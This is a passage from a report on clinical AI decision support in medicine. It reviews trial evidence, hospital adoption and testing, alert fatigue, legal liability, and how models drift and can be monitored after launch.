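Trials of risk scores and signal readers began earlier than trials of language models, and their results vary widely. Jain and colleagues describe six randomised trials in primary care, including one by Yao and colleagues (2021) on electrocardiograms (ECGs) and one by Boustani and colleagues (2025) on dementia. The table below shows five of the six. The other tested a tool for preventing falls linked to medicines. The tool helped doctors and patients make decisions together, but its effect on whether the medicines changed was unclear. *Integrating artificial intelligence into venous thromboembolism care* (Moreno, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital trial by Huang and colleagues on preventing blood clots. Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues (2024) tested ECG alerts in Taiwanese hospitals.

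| System | Patients in the trial | Outcome | With the system | Without it | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG reader for weak heart function | 22,641 | New diagnoses | 2.1% | 1.6% | Yes |
| Dementia marker alone | 5,325 | New diagnoses | 10.3% | 12.4% | No |
| Dementia marker with a questionnaire | Same trial | New diagnoses | 15.4% | 12.4% | Yes |
| Prompts about HIV prevention drugs | Not given | Patients starting this care | 6% | 4.5% | No |
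| Asthma report for children's doctors | 184 | Asthma attacks | 12% | 15% | No |
| Advice for physiotherapists from similar past cases | 724 | Important gain in function | 59.7% | 70.3% | Yes, worse |
| Clot-prevention alerts | 19,785 | Clots acquired in hospital | 0.27% | 0.50% | Yes |
| ECG alerts for high risk of death | 15,965 | Deaths within 90 days | 3.6% | 4.3% | Yes, narrowly |

The first four rows show what clinicians did. In the trial by Yao and colleagues, software read routine ECGs for signs that the heart was pumping weakly, and doctors found about five more cases per 1,000 patients. Effective drugs exist for this condition, so earlier diagnosis probably helps. But the trial didn't test whether these patients lived longer or felt better.

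The dementia marker searches health records for patterns that suggest undiagnosed dementia. On its own, it did not lead doctors to diagnose more cases or order more assessments. Adding a questionnaire for patients raised the diagnosis rate, perhaps because doctors find a patient's own account of memory trouble harder to dismiss than a computer's flag. The trial had no group that used the questionnaire without the marker, so the questionnaire alone may have caused the increase.

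In the physiotherapy study, fewer patients improved with decision support than with usual care. The system found similar past patients and showed what had helped them. The gap was 10.6 percentage points, smaller than the 15 points the researchers had set in advance as important. Chance may explain the gap better than harm from the system, because the physiotherapists used the system little, and mainly to confirm what they already intended to do.

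The clot-prevention trial is puzzling in the opposite way. Hospital-acquired clots fell by 46%, yet Moreno and colleagues report no increase in the share of patients who received preventive treatment, or in the share whose treatment was appropriate. The trial's software gathered facts from the coded and free-text parts of the record, recalculated several standard risk scores every six hours, and texted doctors about high-risk patients.

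Doctors used compression devices 24% more and drug treatment somewhat more intensively, so better treatment of the same patients could explain part of the fall in clots. Clots were also rare. If the two groups were about equal in size, roughly 27 patients had clots instead of 49. The trial should be repeated before other hospitals count on a 46% reduction.

Lin's trial is the best evidence that an AI alert can save lives. The software used ECGs to estimate patients' risk of death and warned doctors about those at high risk. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, caution that the benefit was concentrated in this high-risk group. That is to be expected, because the alerts concerned only those patients. The stronger reason for caution is that the confidence interval for the overall effect ran from a 1% to a 30% reduction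 in deaths.

In a smaller American trial, Taj and colleagues also found that patients benefited when a sepsis alert in one emergency department went to pharmacists as well as doctors. Patients received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital instead of 22.5. The pharmacists may have been as important as the prediction, since they could prepare the drug while the doctor was busy.

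### Breast screening

Screening trials can follow enough people to detect small differences. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard reading or to a system in which software first scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. The group screened with the software needed 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, compared with 5.0 in the standard group.

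Finding more cancers does not prove that women benefit, because some of the extra cancers would never have caused symptoms. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Many are cancers that the radiologists missed or that grew quickly, so a screening method that finds more of the dangerous cancers should lead to fewer interval cancers.

The main results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a reduction of 12%, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to show that the interval cancer rate with AI was no more than 20% higher. It did, but it did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

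For a health service short of radiologists, this is a good result even without proof of fewer interval cancers, because the screening was at least comparable and needed far fewer readings. Finding out whether fewer women die of breast cancer would take many more years.

### Why before-and-after studies are weaker

Some of the most striking claims about mortality come from non-randomised studies. In the review by Taj and colleagues, four of nine studies reported fewer deaths, but only one of the four, Lin's, was randomised.

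The simplest study design compares deaths before and after a hospital switches a system on. Other changes over the same period, such as new staff, a milder flu season or a campaign to treat sepsis faster, can also explain the difference. Hospitals often introduce an alert as part of such a campaign.

The alert can also change which patients the study counts. Suppose a hospital records 100 patients with sepsis in a year, and 20 of them die. After it introduces an alert, doctors test more people and record 25 more patients, who have milder sepsis. One of the 25 dies, and would have died without the alert. The recorded death rate falls from 20% to 16.8% (21 of 125), although the alert has not saved anyone.

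Aaron Boussina and colleagues (2024) used a more careful version of this design in two emergency departments in San Diego. They built a statistical model of what would have happened without their sepsis alert and estimated that the alert reduced deaths among sepsis patients by 17%. The model can account for trends that were already under way, but not for other changes that occurred when the alert was introduced.

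Adams and colleagues (2022) analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five American hospitals and found fewer deaths when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no one did. But clinicians may respond faster on quiet wards or to patients with obvious symptoms, and those patients might have done better anyway. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study can't show what would have happened without one.

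A study by Escobar and colleagues (2020) is stronger than either. It covered 19 hospitals that introduced a deterioration alert at different times. The software calculated a risk score every hour, and nurses at a remote centre reviewed high scores before contacting the ward. Among 43,949 hospital stays in which the score crossed the threshold, the adjusted risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower at hospitals with live alerts than at hospitals still waiting for them.

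This design avoids two of the problems. The same score identified patients in both groups, so extra diagnoses could not dilute the death rate, and the hospitals still waiting to start provide a comparison from the same period. But the order in which hospitals started was not random. Those that were ready early may have been improving in other ways, and the adjustment can only account for recorded differences. The result is good reason to run a randomised trial of deterioration alerts. The service also had its own nurses, so a hospital that buys only the software should not expect the same effect.

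### What the reviews of 2026 found

Jain and colleagues searched for studies of AI decision support in real primary care, published from 2011 to 2025, and found ten. Only two, the asthma and physiotherapy trials, measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, and neither showed a benefit. The Kenyan trial came out too late for the review, but it would not have changed that conclusion.

*AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) used somewhat different criteria and found 11 studies. Workflow improved more consistently than patients' health, and tools did best on well-defined tasks such as screening and referral. All four randomised trials had a high risk of bias. Only two of the 11 studies had planned in advance to measure safety, and none reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it. Without that figure, readers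 of a trial that finds no benefit can't tell whether the advice was poor or clinicians ignored it.

A broader review, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026), classed 40 of 54 randomised trials of healthcare AI as positive. Only 15 of the 54 tested prediction and decision support, and their results were mixed, depending on how well the system fitted into clinicians' work. Another 22 tested chatbots and other programs that patients mostly use directly, and 17 tested systems that recognise patterns, such as software that highlights growths during a colonoscopy.

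The review also counted a trial as positive if it succeeded on its own main outcome, whatever that was. The ECG trial by Yao and colleagues therefore counts as a success because doctors made more diagnoses, whereas Jain and colleagues would ask whether the patients did better. The two reviews can both be right. The first mainly shows that AI often achieves its immediate aim, and the review by Jain and colleagues mainly shows that few studies have measured effects beyond that aim.

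Trials of language models are especially scarce. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Sivanathan and colleagues, citing that review, report that only 19 of them, about one in 240, were prospective randomised trials with real-world data.

### Do trials test models that are already out of date?

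People often respond to disappointing trials by saying that the technology tested is now out of date. The Kenyan trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and much stronger models were available by the time the results appeared. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for one moment rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

The reply is partly right. A newer model should give less harmful advice and may flag dangerous cases that GPT-4o marked green, so we can't assume the Kenyan result applies to every later model.

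But in the review of red alerts, the panel objected to the advice in 42 of 1,000 cases and to the officer's response in 716, which suggests that the model's knowledge was not the main obstacle. A perfect model would eliminate the 42 objections to the advice, but it would help with the others only if officers followed it more readily. A better model also can't do much for the many primary care patients who would recover anyway.

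Clinics also don't always want the most capable model. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly, since advice is awkward to act on once the officer has explained the treatment to the patient. A stronger model could bring new risks if officers trusted it more and checked less for its remaining mistakes. The argument that newer models will do better is a reason to test them, but it can't replace a trial result.

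Trial results could also be published sooner. Enrolling patients in Kenya took 12 weeks. The journal received the paper five months after enrolment ended and took nearly six more months to accept it, in June 2026. Publishing the results as soon as the analysis was ready would have avoided much of this delay.

Another remedy is to test the service instead of one version of the model. AI Consult can run on any general language model, and Penda assigned officers at random in its 2025 rollout as part of ordinary quality improvement. Penda could do so again each time it makes a major change.

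Such a test would need many patients, but Penda's network records about 400,000 visits a year. In 2025, a little under half of visits were eligible and had the patient's consent. At that rate, the test could include 50,000 visits in a little over three months. Measuring what happened to the patients would be difficult, because research assistants could not easily telephone them all. Penda would have to rely on routine records of return visits and hospital referrals, which miss patients who go elsewhere.

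## What keeps hospitals and clinicians from using a tested system?

In 2025, 81% of American hospitals used AI. Some 69% used predictive AI, such as risk scores, and 77% used generative AI, such as language models. These estimates come from *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which weighted survey answers from 2,203 hospitals to represent the whole country.

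| Use | Share of US hospitals in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Writing notes from recordings of visits | 73% |
| Predicting risks for inpatients, such as sepsis | 70% |
| Finding high-risk outpatients | 59% |
| Helping to read medical images | 55% |
| "Clinical decision support" | 54% |
| Recommending treatments | 41% |

The survey form listed clinical decision support separately, so a hospital that uses only a sepsis score may not have ticked it.

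Hospitals' use of generative AI built into the health record roughly doubled in a year, from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Richwine and her co-authors describe the 77% as more than double the 2024 rate, which slightly overstates the growth. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), the source of the 2024 figure, counted only generative AI built into the health record, while the 77% is a broader measure.

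The World Health Organization (WHO) reports that 32 countries in Europe, or 64% of those in its survey, use AI-assisted diagnostics. UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems* reports that most of the EU's 27 members use AI tools in clinical settings. These are counts of countries, so they don't show how many hospitals or patients the tools reach.

### How many hospitals test what they use

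A study by Paige Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs* drew attention to how little testing hospitals do. In 2023, only 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy, and 44% for bias, according to *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025). *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives newer government figures for hospitals that use predictive AI.

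| Type of check | At least some models, 2023 | At least some models, 2024 | Most or all models, 2023 | Most or all models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| Evaluation after launch | Not asked | 79% | Not asked | 58% |

The older figures of 61% and 44% are close to the 2023 shares for "most or all models", so comparing them with the 82% and 74% for 2024 would greatly overstate how much testing improved.

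Few hospitals said they tested nothing. Most of those that didn't report testing said they didn't know whether it had been done (15% for accuracy and 21% for bias), even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's computer systems. The answers also don't show how good the tests were. A hospital could answer yes whether it had checked a model against a few hundred old records or run a silent trial.

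Hospitals that test their predictive models more thoroughly seem to adopt generative AI more slowly. Everson and colleagues studied hospitals that used generative AI in 2024 or planned to within a year. Half of those that ran all three checks on most of their predictive models had already started using generative AI, compared with more than three-quarters of those that ran just one check. The difference remained after adjustment for size, ownership and other characteristics, but it can't show that testing caused the delay.

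Many hospitals were still running version 1 of Epic's sepsis model three years after Epic released version 2, which was more accurate.

### Connecting the system to the hospital

A hospital's choice of record software strongly predicts whether it uses AI. In 2024, 90% of hospitals with Epic, the market-leading record system, used predictive AI, compared with 50% of other hospitals, according to Chang and colleagues. Richer hospitals tend to buy Epic, but Richwine and colleagues still found a gap of 21 percentage points in the 2025 data after adjusting for operating margin, size and other factors.

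Of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 80% had at least one model from their record vendor, probably because those models are convenient. A record vendor's model already has access to the patient's data and a place on the clinician's screen, whereas somebody has to build and maintain a connection for an outside product. Image readers are an exception, since they can connect to the separate system that stores scans. Of the hospitals that use them, 73% get them only from sources other than their record vendor.

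Installing AI in hospitals can be slow even when the government pays for it. In 2023, England's National Health Service began a £21 million programme to put AI for chest scans and X-rays into 66 hospital trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals. Digital Health's *It’s harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study* reports that contracting took four to ten months longer than planned. By June 2025, 18 months after the contracts were due, 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the tools on patients. According to Healthcare in Europe, the researchers found that the main obstacles were busy staff, scepticism about AI, and ageing computer systems that differed from hospital to hospital.

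Once connected, the model may receive different data from what its developers used. A file format problem caused the Toronto kidney model to fail, but the effect is usually smaller and easier to miss. Erkin Ötleş and colleagues measured it at the University of Michigan in *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), using a model that predicts infections caught in hospital. Its AUROC was 0.778 on past records and 0.767 in a year of live use, and its calibration also got worse. They traced most of the gap to differences in how the live system extracted and processed the data, and little of it to changes in the patients. A hospital could accept a loss of 0.011, but it would have to run the same comparison to know whether its own loss was that small.

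### Staff time and payment

Testing takes skilled people away from other work. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models for advance care planning* (2022), Jonathan Lu and colleagues at Stanford audited two models that identify patients who might want to discuss end-of-life care. The work took 115 hours of staff time, which a large hospital can spare, but it was spread over eight to ten months, partly because clinicians had to supply judgements to compare with the models' predictions.

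Small hospitals also have too few patients for a proper calibration check, which takes nearly 6,700 if 3% have the condition. A 25-bed hospital that is always full and has an average stay of four days admits about 2,300 people a year. It would need almost three years of admissions to check one model, and it could not choose an alert threshold with much confidence before then. Such a hospital would do better to pool its results with similar hospitals or rely on a regional body for testing.

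Insurers rarely pay extra for the use of these systems. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, generally pays a hospital a fixed amount for an inpatient stay, based largely on the diagnosis. A hospital that uses a sepsis alert receives no extra payment, so it recovers the cost only if the alert shortens stays or prevents expensive complications. Some AI tools have their own billing codes. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023) searched 11 billion US insurance claims for these codes in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*. They found about 67,000 claims for software that assesses the heart's arteries, 15,000 for software that detects diabetic eye disease, and far fewer for anything else.

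Hospitals' decisions about buying and using AI seem to depend on money. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of AI-using hospitals that applied predictive AI to billing rose from 36% to 61%, while the share using it to recommend treatments rose by only two percentage points. In 2025, hospitals with the highest operating margins were 13 percentage points more likely than others to use predictive AI. In WHO's European survey, 78% of countries named cost as a major obstacle. But the English programme had central funding and still ran late, so money alone doesn't remove the other barriers.

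### Interruptions and fading use

A system that a hospital has bought, connected and tested helps only if clinicians pay attention to it. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary care clinicians responded to rule-based reminders. With each additional reminder in a visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one. A new AI alert therefore competes for attention with the hospital's existing alerts, and may make clinicians less likely to act on those too. Removing a few useless old alerts could improve clinicians' response to a new one more than making it more accurate would.

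Optional advice avoids the interruption, but clinicians may not look at it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week study of SHAKED, which combines several language models to advise emergency doctors. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no harm to patients. Yet use fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks.

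Doctors also used SHAKED less as a shift went on. Each extra hour reduced the odds of opening it by 28%. A doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 21% chance after four hours and a 7% chance after eight.

Yesil blames exhaustion for the decline. That may explain the fall within a shift, but it doesn't easily explain the fall over the month, since shifts presumably didn't get longer between the first week and the fourth. Perhaps the novelty wore off, or the doctors decided the tool wasn't worth their time. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units, and a saving of about nine minutes on consultations could have been due to chance. Doctors were more willing to use the tool for radiology consultations, which suggests they were choosing to use it where it helped.

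Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, studied a language model built into the health record of an American academic medical centre. Staff used it often, 74,729 times between September 2025 and April 2026, or about 335 times a day. They rated only 1.6% of its answers, so it is harder to tell whether they found them useful. In the 878 ratings the team analysed, users rejected a third of the answers.

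| User | Ratings | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 346 | 33% |
| Registered nurses | 189 | 32% |
| Nurse practitioners | 142 | 17% |
| Patient flow coordinators | 48 | 69% |

The contrast was sharpest in cardiology, where physicians rejected 9 of 10 answers and nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. One physician, who had asked for a timeline of a patient's history, called the answer "the worst example I've seen of false information being presented". Unell and colleagues suggest that physicians expect more detail, while a general summary is enough for nurse practitioners' work. The nurse practitioners may also have missed errors. Nobody checked the answers independently, so we can't tell from the ratings why the two groups differed, and a high acceptance rate isn't evidence that a tool is safe.

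The team also trained a model to predict, before an answer appeared, whether the user would reject it. Its AUROC was 0.72 over the last four and a half months. With a strict threshold, it would have withheld 25 answers, 22 of which users rejected, but let through the other 146 rejected answers. With a loose threshold, it would have caught all but one of the rejected answers, but only by flagging 415 of all 427 answers. Neither setting would spare clinicians much checking. The department and the user's job predicted rejection better than the question did, which supports trying a tool in each department before extending it to the whole hospital.

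Part of the problem is that designers don't always consult the people who will use the system. Evans, Bryant and colleagues, in *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation*, reviewed 32 sets of recommendations for building or evaluating such systems. Nine didn't mention involving clinicians, and none suggested involving them in preparing the data or in monitoring the system after launch.

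### Who can be sued?

Suppose software examines a brain scan and the patient later suffers harm because the radiologist made the wrong decision. In the United States, the patient could sue up to three parties. The radiologist is liable if their care fell below that of a reasonably competent colleague. The hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence, or for its own if it chose or maintained the software carelessly. The developer can be liable for a defective product, but the patient must identify the defect and show that it caused the harm, which is difficult when a doctor made the final decision.

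A radiologist who follows wrong advice from the software cannot use that advice alone as a defence. Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, note that with today's imaging tools the clinician still makes the final decision and remains responsible for the patient. If the radiologist rejects correct advice, the software may leave a record that it flagged a bleed and the radiologist dismissed it, which the patient's lawyer can show to a jury.

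In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how ordinary people judge doctors who accept or reject AI advice. They gave 2,000 American adults a story in which an AI system recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor followed or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed. People judged doctors less harshly for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the system recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly protect doctors. Doctors who fear that following AI advice will always count against them may therefore be too pessimistic.

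In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues had mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

| What the software did | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No software used | 56% | 65% |
| Software missed it too | 50% | 64% |
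| Software found it | 73% | 79% |

Jurors were hardly more lenient toward a radiologist whose software also missed the problem than toward one without software, and the differences could be due to chance. They were clearly harsher on a radiologist who overruled a correct alert. Telling jurors how often the software's alerts are false made them more lenient in the brain bleed case but had no clear effect in the lung cancer case. Hospitals therefore have a legal reason, as well as a medical one, to record how often their own alerts are wrong.

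Neither experiment reproduces a trial, where jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. But doctors who believe the second result might still order a scan or biopsy for every alert to protect themselves. With a sepsis model that raises six false alerts for each true one, they would order many unnecessary tests.

Courts have settled little about liability for injuries from healthcare AI. For *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), Michelle Mello and Neel Guha reviewed about 800 American cases involving software and found few about such injuries. The Supreme Court's 2008 ruling in *Riegel v. Medtronic* protects medical device manufacturers from most state injury claims if the device went through the FDA's full approval process. Most AI devices took a quicker route that doesn't carry this protection, and the FDA doesn't review exempt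 decision support.

The EU has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient harmed by a defect won't have to prove that the developer was careless, and a court can presume the defect, or that it caused the harm, if the technology makes either excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. National law still determines when a doctor is negligent for following or rejecting an AI system's advice. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

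UN News (2025) reports that 86% of countries in the WHO survey called legal uncertainty their main barrier to adopting AI, and only 8% had liability standards for AI in health. The 86% figure reflects governments' opinions, and legal uncertainty doesn't seem to stop US hospitals from buying AI. More than three-quarters of them used generative AI by 2025, although the law was still unsettled. Unclear liability may affect what a clinician does with an alert more than whether the hospital installs the system.

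### Does slow adoption protect patients?

The argument for adopting these systems slowly is that some have looked ready when they weren't. The Toronto kidney model flagged every infant when it first ran on new patients, but doctors were not yet acting on its results. Hospitals that waited before using version 1 of the sepsis model avoided many useless alerts. A faulty model also repeats its mistake in every hospital that installs it, while a careless doctor's mistakes affect only that doctor's patients.

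Delaying the use of a system that works can also lead to deaths, although no one can identify which patients it would have saved. In the Taiwanese trial of ECG alerts, the death rate was 0.7 percentage points lower with the alerts. If that difference is real and holds elsewhere, a hospital that treats 10,000 similar patients a year would have about 70 more deaths for each year it waited to adopt the alerts. The trial's margin of error puts that number between about 4 and about 130.

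Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of an AI alert that automatically calls a hospital's emergency team. The alert avoids one barrier to use, because doctors don't have to decide to open the software. The team answered more calls and fewer inpatients died, but the study shows only an association, so something else may have caused the fall in deaths.

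The case for adopting AI quickly is strongest where clinicians are scarce, because patients who don't get its imperfect advice may have no specialist at all. Breast screening with 44% fewer readings matters more to a region with two radiologists than to one with fifty. But these places are also the least able to test a system or catch its mistakes. In 2025, American critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, were 8 percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI. There was no clear difference for generative AI, for which testing methods are less developed. The tools may also be poorly suited to local working conditions. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* describes rural Chinese doctors who saw many patients a day, were constantly interrupted, and had no time for the long, standardised consultations their software was designed for.

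The Kenyan trial was inconclusive because Agweyu and colleagues could not rule out either a worthwhile benefit or a small harm. For such a cheap tool, that result better justifies careful use alongside a larger trial than a ban or a national rollout.

Waiting protects patients only if somebody uses the time to test the system. Contracts and old computers delayed the English trusts by many months without making the chest tools any safer, while many American hospitals installed models quickly and never checked most of them for bias. A health service that can't install a system everywhere at once could choose the order at random. The hospitals still waiting would then serve as a comparison group for measuring whether the system helps.

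## How can a system be kept safe after it goes live?

A test result describes a system at one moment. After launch, the hospital's patients, records and treatments keep changing, the vendor may replace the model, and clinicians get used to the system. Any of these changes can make a good system unsafe, usually without an error message.

### What changes after launch

For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Bret Nestor and colleagues trained models on older intensive care records from one Boston hospital and tested them on later ones. When the hospital changed its record-keeping system in 2008, the AUROC of a model that predicted deaths fell by 0.29. The new system stored many of the same measurements under different codes, which the model had not been trained on. When the team grouped the codes into clinical concepts, so that every version of "heart rate" counted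 as the same thing, the drop shrank to 0.06.

A gradual decline is harder to notice. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Sharon Davis and colleagues trained seven models on admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. The predicted risks were increasingly too high, largely because kidney injury had become less common. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have missed this, because the models still ranked patients by risk as well as before.

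The mix of patients a hospital treats can also change within weeks. Andrew Wong and colleagues found in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) that the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert each day rose from 9% to 21% when Covid-19 reached the hospitals in 2020. Many of these patients were dangerously ill, so the extra alerts weren't all false, but the University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020.

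An update from the vendor can change what a score means. If a hospital replaced version 1 of Epic's sepsis model with version 2 and left the threshold at 6, instead of raising it to 14 or more, it would probably get far too many alerts. A language model that runs on the vendor's computers can change while the clinician's screen looks the same.

Clinicians' behaviour affects the model's inputs too. Suppose a model has learned that doctors order a lactate test when they are worried. If its alerts prompt nurses to order the test for many more patients, the test no longer indicates worry, and the predictions get worse.

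### When a correct alert looks like a false alarm

Retraining on recent records can help a system adapt to these changes, but those records can be misleading if the system has already helped doctors prevent harm. Suppose 100 patients a year arrive at a hospital with the same pattern of blood pressure and blood results. Without an alert, 40 of them would deteriorate. An alert prompts doctors to treat them early, which prevents 30 of those cases. The model raises an alert when it estimates a risk of at least 20%, and the hospital retrains it each year on the previous year's records.

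| Year | Alert for these patients? | Patients who deteriorate | Risk the model learns from that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No (before launch) | 40 | 40% |
| 2 | Yes | 10 | 10% |
| 3 | No | 40 | 40% |
| 4 | Yes | 10 | 10% |

In year 2 the alert works well, and the records show only 10 deteriorations after 100 alerts. The model retrained on these records rates such patients as fairly low risk and stops flagging them, so 30 people deteriorate in year 3 whom the old model's alerts would have protected. As in the asthma problem, care made the patients look safe, but here the model's alerts prompted that care.

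Retraining on data from all the years together only delays the failure. The model's risk estimate falls to 25% after year 2, 20% after year 3 and 17.5% after year 4, when the alerts stop.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023), Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this kind of feedback with about 130,000 intensive care admissions. A model that predicts deaths lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after being retrained once. The loss depended on the researchers' assumptions about how often doctors acted on the predictions and how well treatment worked.

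One remedy is to withhold some alerts at random. If the hospital withholds one alert in ten, 10 of the 100 patients receive ordinary care, and about 4 of them deteriorate. The hospital can then see that the untreated risk is still about 40%, and can retrain the model with extra weight on those patients. But 10 patients give a very rough estimate. A hospital group with 1,000 such patients could withhold 100 alerts and estimate the risk at between about 30% and 50%.

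The objection to withholding alerts at random is that about 30 of those 100 patients would deteriorate when an alert would have prevented it. To benefit later patients, the hospital would be hiding a warning it believes in from people who may never have agreed to this. The objection seems decisive when the benefit of alerts is as large and certain as in this example. It is much weaker for most real systems, because nobody has shown that their alerts help, and withholding some at random would let a hospital find out. As a compromise, a hospital could withhold alerts only for patients just above the threshold, who probably benefit least from them, although it would then learn little about patients at higher risk.

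Other remedies don't require withholding alerts, but they depend on assumptions. Developers can record which patients received an alert and treatment, then estimate what would have happened without them. The estimate will be wrong if doctors treated some patients for reasons that aren't in the record. Developers can also keep training on records from before the launch, until those records are out of date. Dropping every treated patient from the training data is worse, because it removes the sickest people.

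### A monitoring plan

Monitoring has to work with small numbers. Suppose the invented hospital from the start, with 30 cases among 1,000 patients, sees that many patients every month. Its system flags 121 of them, 24 correctly. A plan for this hospital might look like this:

| What to measure | How often | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or strangely coded inputs | Daily | Pause the alerts if an essential input stops arriving |
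| Number of patients flagged | Monthly | Investigate below 90 or above 152 |
| Share of alerts that staff act on | Monthly | Interview staff if it falls by a quarter |
| Predicted cases against actual cases | Quarterly | Recalibrate if they differ by more than 25% |
| PPV | Quarterly | Switch off below 10% |
| Sensitivity, overall and by patient group | Yearly | Retrain or change the threshold below 70% |
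| Results on a fixed set of test cases | Before every update | Refuse the update if they get worse |

The limits of 90 and 152 are three standard deviations from the usual 121, so values would rarely fall outside them by chance alone. The PPV limit suits clinicians who will accept nine unnecessary reviews to find one case. If a system prevents the event it predicts, a falling PPV could mean that treatment is working, so the hospital has to allow for this feedback problem.

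Sensitivity takes the longest to check. If it fell from 80% to 70%, the system would catch about 21 patients a month instead of 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over a year it would catch 252 of 360 instead of 288, and the decline would be clear. The daily check of inputs is therefore valuable even though it doesn't measure accuracy directly. It could have revealed the Boston coding change within a day.

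Monitoring protects patients only if someone has the authority to act on the results. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, urged buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

### When the true outcome arrives late or never

It can take a month to learn whether a model that predicts death within 30 days was right. A cancer missed at breast screening may not appear until shortly before the next screening, a year or more later, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model.

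A language model's advice may never lead to a clear outcome by which to judge it. If the software suggests asking about a patient's travel and the patient recovers, the recovery doesn't show whether the suggestion was good. Users' ratings are a poor substitute, because staff at the American medical centre described earlier rated only 1.6% of answers.

Hospitals can ask clinicians to review a random sample of answers. This works for common faults but can miss rare ones. If 8% of answers contain harmful advice, a sample of 100 will include about eight of them. But if one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including one.

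Software could review many more AI outputs than clinicians can. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes an FDA contract to test, on a million examinations, whether several language models can judge AI-written radiology reports. The judging models may miss the same things as the model that wrote the reports, so clinicians would still have to check a sample of the verdicts.

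The hospital also needs a rule for how much evidence is enough to accept a system's diagnoses without review. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, propose one for language models. Before launch, the hospital checks the diagnoses that the system would accept automatically. It allows automatic acceptance only if the lower end of the confidence interval for their accuracy is at least 95%. Under this rule, 970 correct diagnoses out of 1,000 are enough, but 97 out of 100 are not, because the lower end is then about 93%. When they tested a small model on cases from many specialties, it was right only 48% of the time, and the rule sent every case to a clinician. A hospital could apply the same rule every quarter if clinicians kept checking a sample of the accepted cases.

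### American rules on updates and surveillance

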